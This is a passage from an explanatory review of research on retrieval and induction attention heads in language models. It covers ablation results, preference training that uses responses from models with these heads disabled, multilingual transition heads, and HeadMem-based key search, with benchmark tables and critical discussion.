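$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

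where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the intact response more strongly than the original did.

Disabling the retrieval heads affected the model's output even though the instructions averaged only 64 tokens. When the prompt asked for an introduction to a company called Chengdu Push Bio-technology, the model without its retrieval heads shortened the name to "Chengdu" and got the address wrong. With the same number of other heads disabled, it gave the full name and the correct address.

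Ma and Okazaki evaluated the trained models on HELMET, a benchmark with seven kinds of long-context task. The table shows average scores at 128,000 tokens. In the control conditions, the rejected responses came from a smaller model or from a copy with random non-retrieval heads disabled.

| Source of the rejected responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.4 | 44.7 |
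| Smaller model | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| Non-retrieval heads disabled | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Retrieval heads disabled | 48.7 | 45.6 |

For Llama, disabling retrieval heads added 2.3 points, of which about 1.5 were specific to those heads. The clearest gains were in writing with citations (from 3.1 to 5.3) and ranking passages (from 13.7 to 18.2), neither of which looks much like a needle test. Recall of synthetic needles hardly changed because it was already at 95.

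For Qwen, training on any of these contrasts helped about equally. The paper gives two scores, 45.9 and 45.4, for a control that disabled heads at random, so it is unclear whether targeting retrieval heads was any better. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between models to how concentrated the retrieval heads are. In Llama, a few heads have high scores and the rest have low ones, so disabling the top heads makes the responses much worse and gives training a clear contrast. In Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, retrieval is spread over more heads, so the others can partly compensate when the top ones are disabled. The rejected responses are then closer to the preferred ones, which leaves less to learn from.

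This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It covers four models, and the scores of one, Olmo-3-7B-Think, aren't comparable with the rest because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The ranking of the others by gain depends on the length of the text. At 8,000 tokens, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 1.8 points and Qwen3 0.6, but at 64,000 tokens Qwen3 gained 1.4 and Olmo 0.6. A more direct test would measure how different the two responses are for each model and check whether that predicts the gain.

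The training changed the heads it targeted. In Llama, the average retrieval score rose by 0.051 among the 40 targeted heads and by 0.001 among the rest. This doesn't prove that the stronger heads caused the better performance, since other changes from the same training might have caused it. Restoring those heads' original weights after training would help show how much of the gain depends on them.

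### Retrieval across languages

Running the needle test in other languages changes its words but not its format. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) hid English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans needles in Wikipedia text. They counted every head with a retrieval score of at least 0.01, a tenth of Wu and colleagues' threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the heads that qualified in at least one language qualified in all five. The figure was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 42% in Phi-3.5.

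Patel and colleagues then put the needle in one language and had the model answer in another. The model can't answer by copying words from the needle, so the ordinary retrieval score would miss a head that attends to an English word while the model generates its German translation. They used another language model to match each generated token to its counterpart in the needle, and gave a head credit for attending to that counterpart. They call high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. In a check against human annotations, 67% of the matches were correct, and the matching model found 89% of the matches that people had marked.

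In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 25 retrieval heads and the top 25 transition heads had 8 to 10 heads in common, depending on the language. Two random sets of 25 heads would share about one. The strongest transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, and many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last few layers.

Patel and colleagues disabled 25 heads at a time on tasks where the question and the answer were in the same language. The table shows accuracy on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, averaged over four languages.

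| Heads disabled | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 24.7% |
| Random | 52.0% | 23.3% |
| Retrieval | 38.9% | 19.7% |
| Transition | 6.7% | 7.7% |

They take this as evidence that transition heads turn the model's internal concepts into words of the output language. The heads may also do something broader. In English, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 3.6%, although the task needed no translation. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning in German, 64% of Qwen's analysed errors with the transition heads disabled were losses of coherence, such as repetition or nonsense, compared with 13% with retrieval heads disabled.

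A model that can no longer write coherently will fail almost any task, so these losses don't measure retrieval alone. The random heads also came from the whole model instead of the same layers, so the middle layers may just be more fragile. The study does show that a head can matter greatly for answering without being a top copying head. Gema and colleagues found the same on NoLiMa.

### Heads that can search with the question alone

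*HeadMem* provides evidence that some of these heads can search a text that was never in the same prompt as the question. It processes a long text in separate chunks of 4,096 tokens before any question is asked, and stores the keys of 16 selected heads. It later searches those keys using only the question, and the model answers from the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B and texts of 128,000 tokens, the selected tokens contained the answer to 80.9% of the questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard word-matching search method.

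The model also relies on these heads when it reads normally. At 32,000 tokens, masking them reduced Llama's score on a mixture of needle, variable-tracking and question-answering tasks from 82.5 to 54.4. Masking 16 random heads from the same layers reduced it only to a median of 79.3.

However, three of the 23 random sets did at least as much damage as the selected heads. Each contained one of two heads in layer 8 that the selection had missed. Masking one of them alone caused a drop of 16.9 points, and masking the other caused a drop of 10.3. These heads may do something that the attention-based score can't detect, such as preparing information for a later head.

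As a group, the selected heads in both Llama and Mistral resemble induction heads. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the score used for selection and the induction score was 0.70 in Llama and 0.45 in Mistral. Qwen2.5-7B's selected heads, which attend to the matching word itself, had a lower average induction score than its other heads (0.009 against 0.039).

*HeadMem* describes these heads as matching tokens. Its claim that they miss evidence sharing no token with the question is too strong, given its own results on NoLiMa, where the question and the needle have no useful words in common. The table gives the share of samples in which the 2,048 selected tokens included the needle. The second column gives the approximate share for a random selection.

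| Length of the text | Random selection | BM25 | *HeadMem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 26% | 16% | 73% |
| 32,000 tokens | 6% | 0% | 36% |
| 128,000 tokens | 2% | 1% | 8% |

At 32,000 tokens, the heads found the needle about six times as often as chance but still missed it most of the time. Llama's top two heads, both in layer 2, reached only 11%, so much of this ability must come from heads in later layers. By those layers, the vectors at "Semper Opera House" may already contain information about Dresden that a head can match.

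Chains of facts were harder. In variable tracking, the selection never included all five statements of a chain, because the question's words lead only to the first. When the researchers added the statements by hand, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so it could follow the chain once it had the evidence. The selection failed because it searched only once, using the question alone. In normal use, the same heads can search again using what the model has found so far.

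These results make "retrieval head" a slightly misleading name. It describes what a head did in one test, while "induction head" describes how a head chooses where to look, and the same head can be both. Wu and colleagues argue that the two differ because retrieval heads redirect information without inferring a pattern. The overlap in Llama makes a sharp division hard to defend, at least for heads selected this way. Wu and colleagues selected their heads using a different score, and those heads may behave differently. A model could use such heads whenever it needs something from earlier in the text, including a company's name in a short prompt.

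### A general lookup or one easy format?

Needle tasks may expose a general operation that models use to look things up, or they may identify heads that suit one easy format, in which a short, distinctive answer follows words from the question.

The losses on news questions and the gains in citation and passage ranking suggest that the heads perform a general operation. *HeadMem* supports this with a direct test of transfer, in which Llama's heads were selected using only needle and variable-tracking tasks. The model then scored 39.7 on six question-answering tasks with real documents, compared with 41.9 when the selection also included question-answering examples. Heads selected on synthetic tasks alone evidently also work on real text, although BM25 did about as well, at 39.9.

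Other results favour the narrower reading. Even the highest retrieval score in Qwen3-8B was close to zero on NoLiMa, and the heads that found supporting passages on SummHay were mostly different from those that copied answers. QRHead also found better heads for search when it used realistic examples instead of needles.

Needle tasks may also demand less of the heads than they seem to. In one *HeadMem* test, a text contained eight needles with different keys, and the selection for any one question included the answers to all the others. The heads had found everything that looked like a needle, and the 2,048-token selection had room for all of it, so the task didn't require them to respond to the specific question. They did respond to it with SQuAD paragraphs at 32,000 tokens, where the selection always contained the answer to its own question but contained another question's answer only 24%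 of the time.

Finding text that matches something in the question and fetching what goes with it helps with many tasks, and this operation seems more general than any particular list of heads. The heads that copy an answer word for word overlap considerably across tasks, but those that locate the evidence vary more, especially when the match depends on meaning or the answer has to be worded differently from the evidence.

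A crossed experiment could measure this more directly. The experimenter would use the same score to select two equally long lists of heads, one from the needle task and one from real documents, and then disable each list on both tasks. If the lookup heads are general, disabling the needle list should hurt performance on real documents nearly as much as disabling the list chosen from those documents. If it hurts much less, the needle task has selected heads specific to its format.
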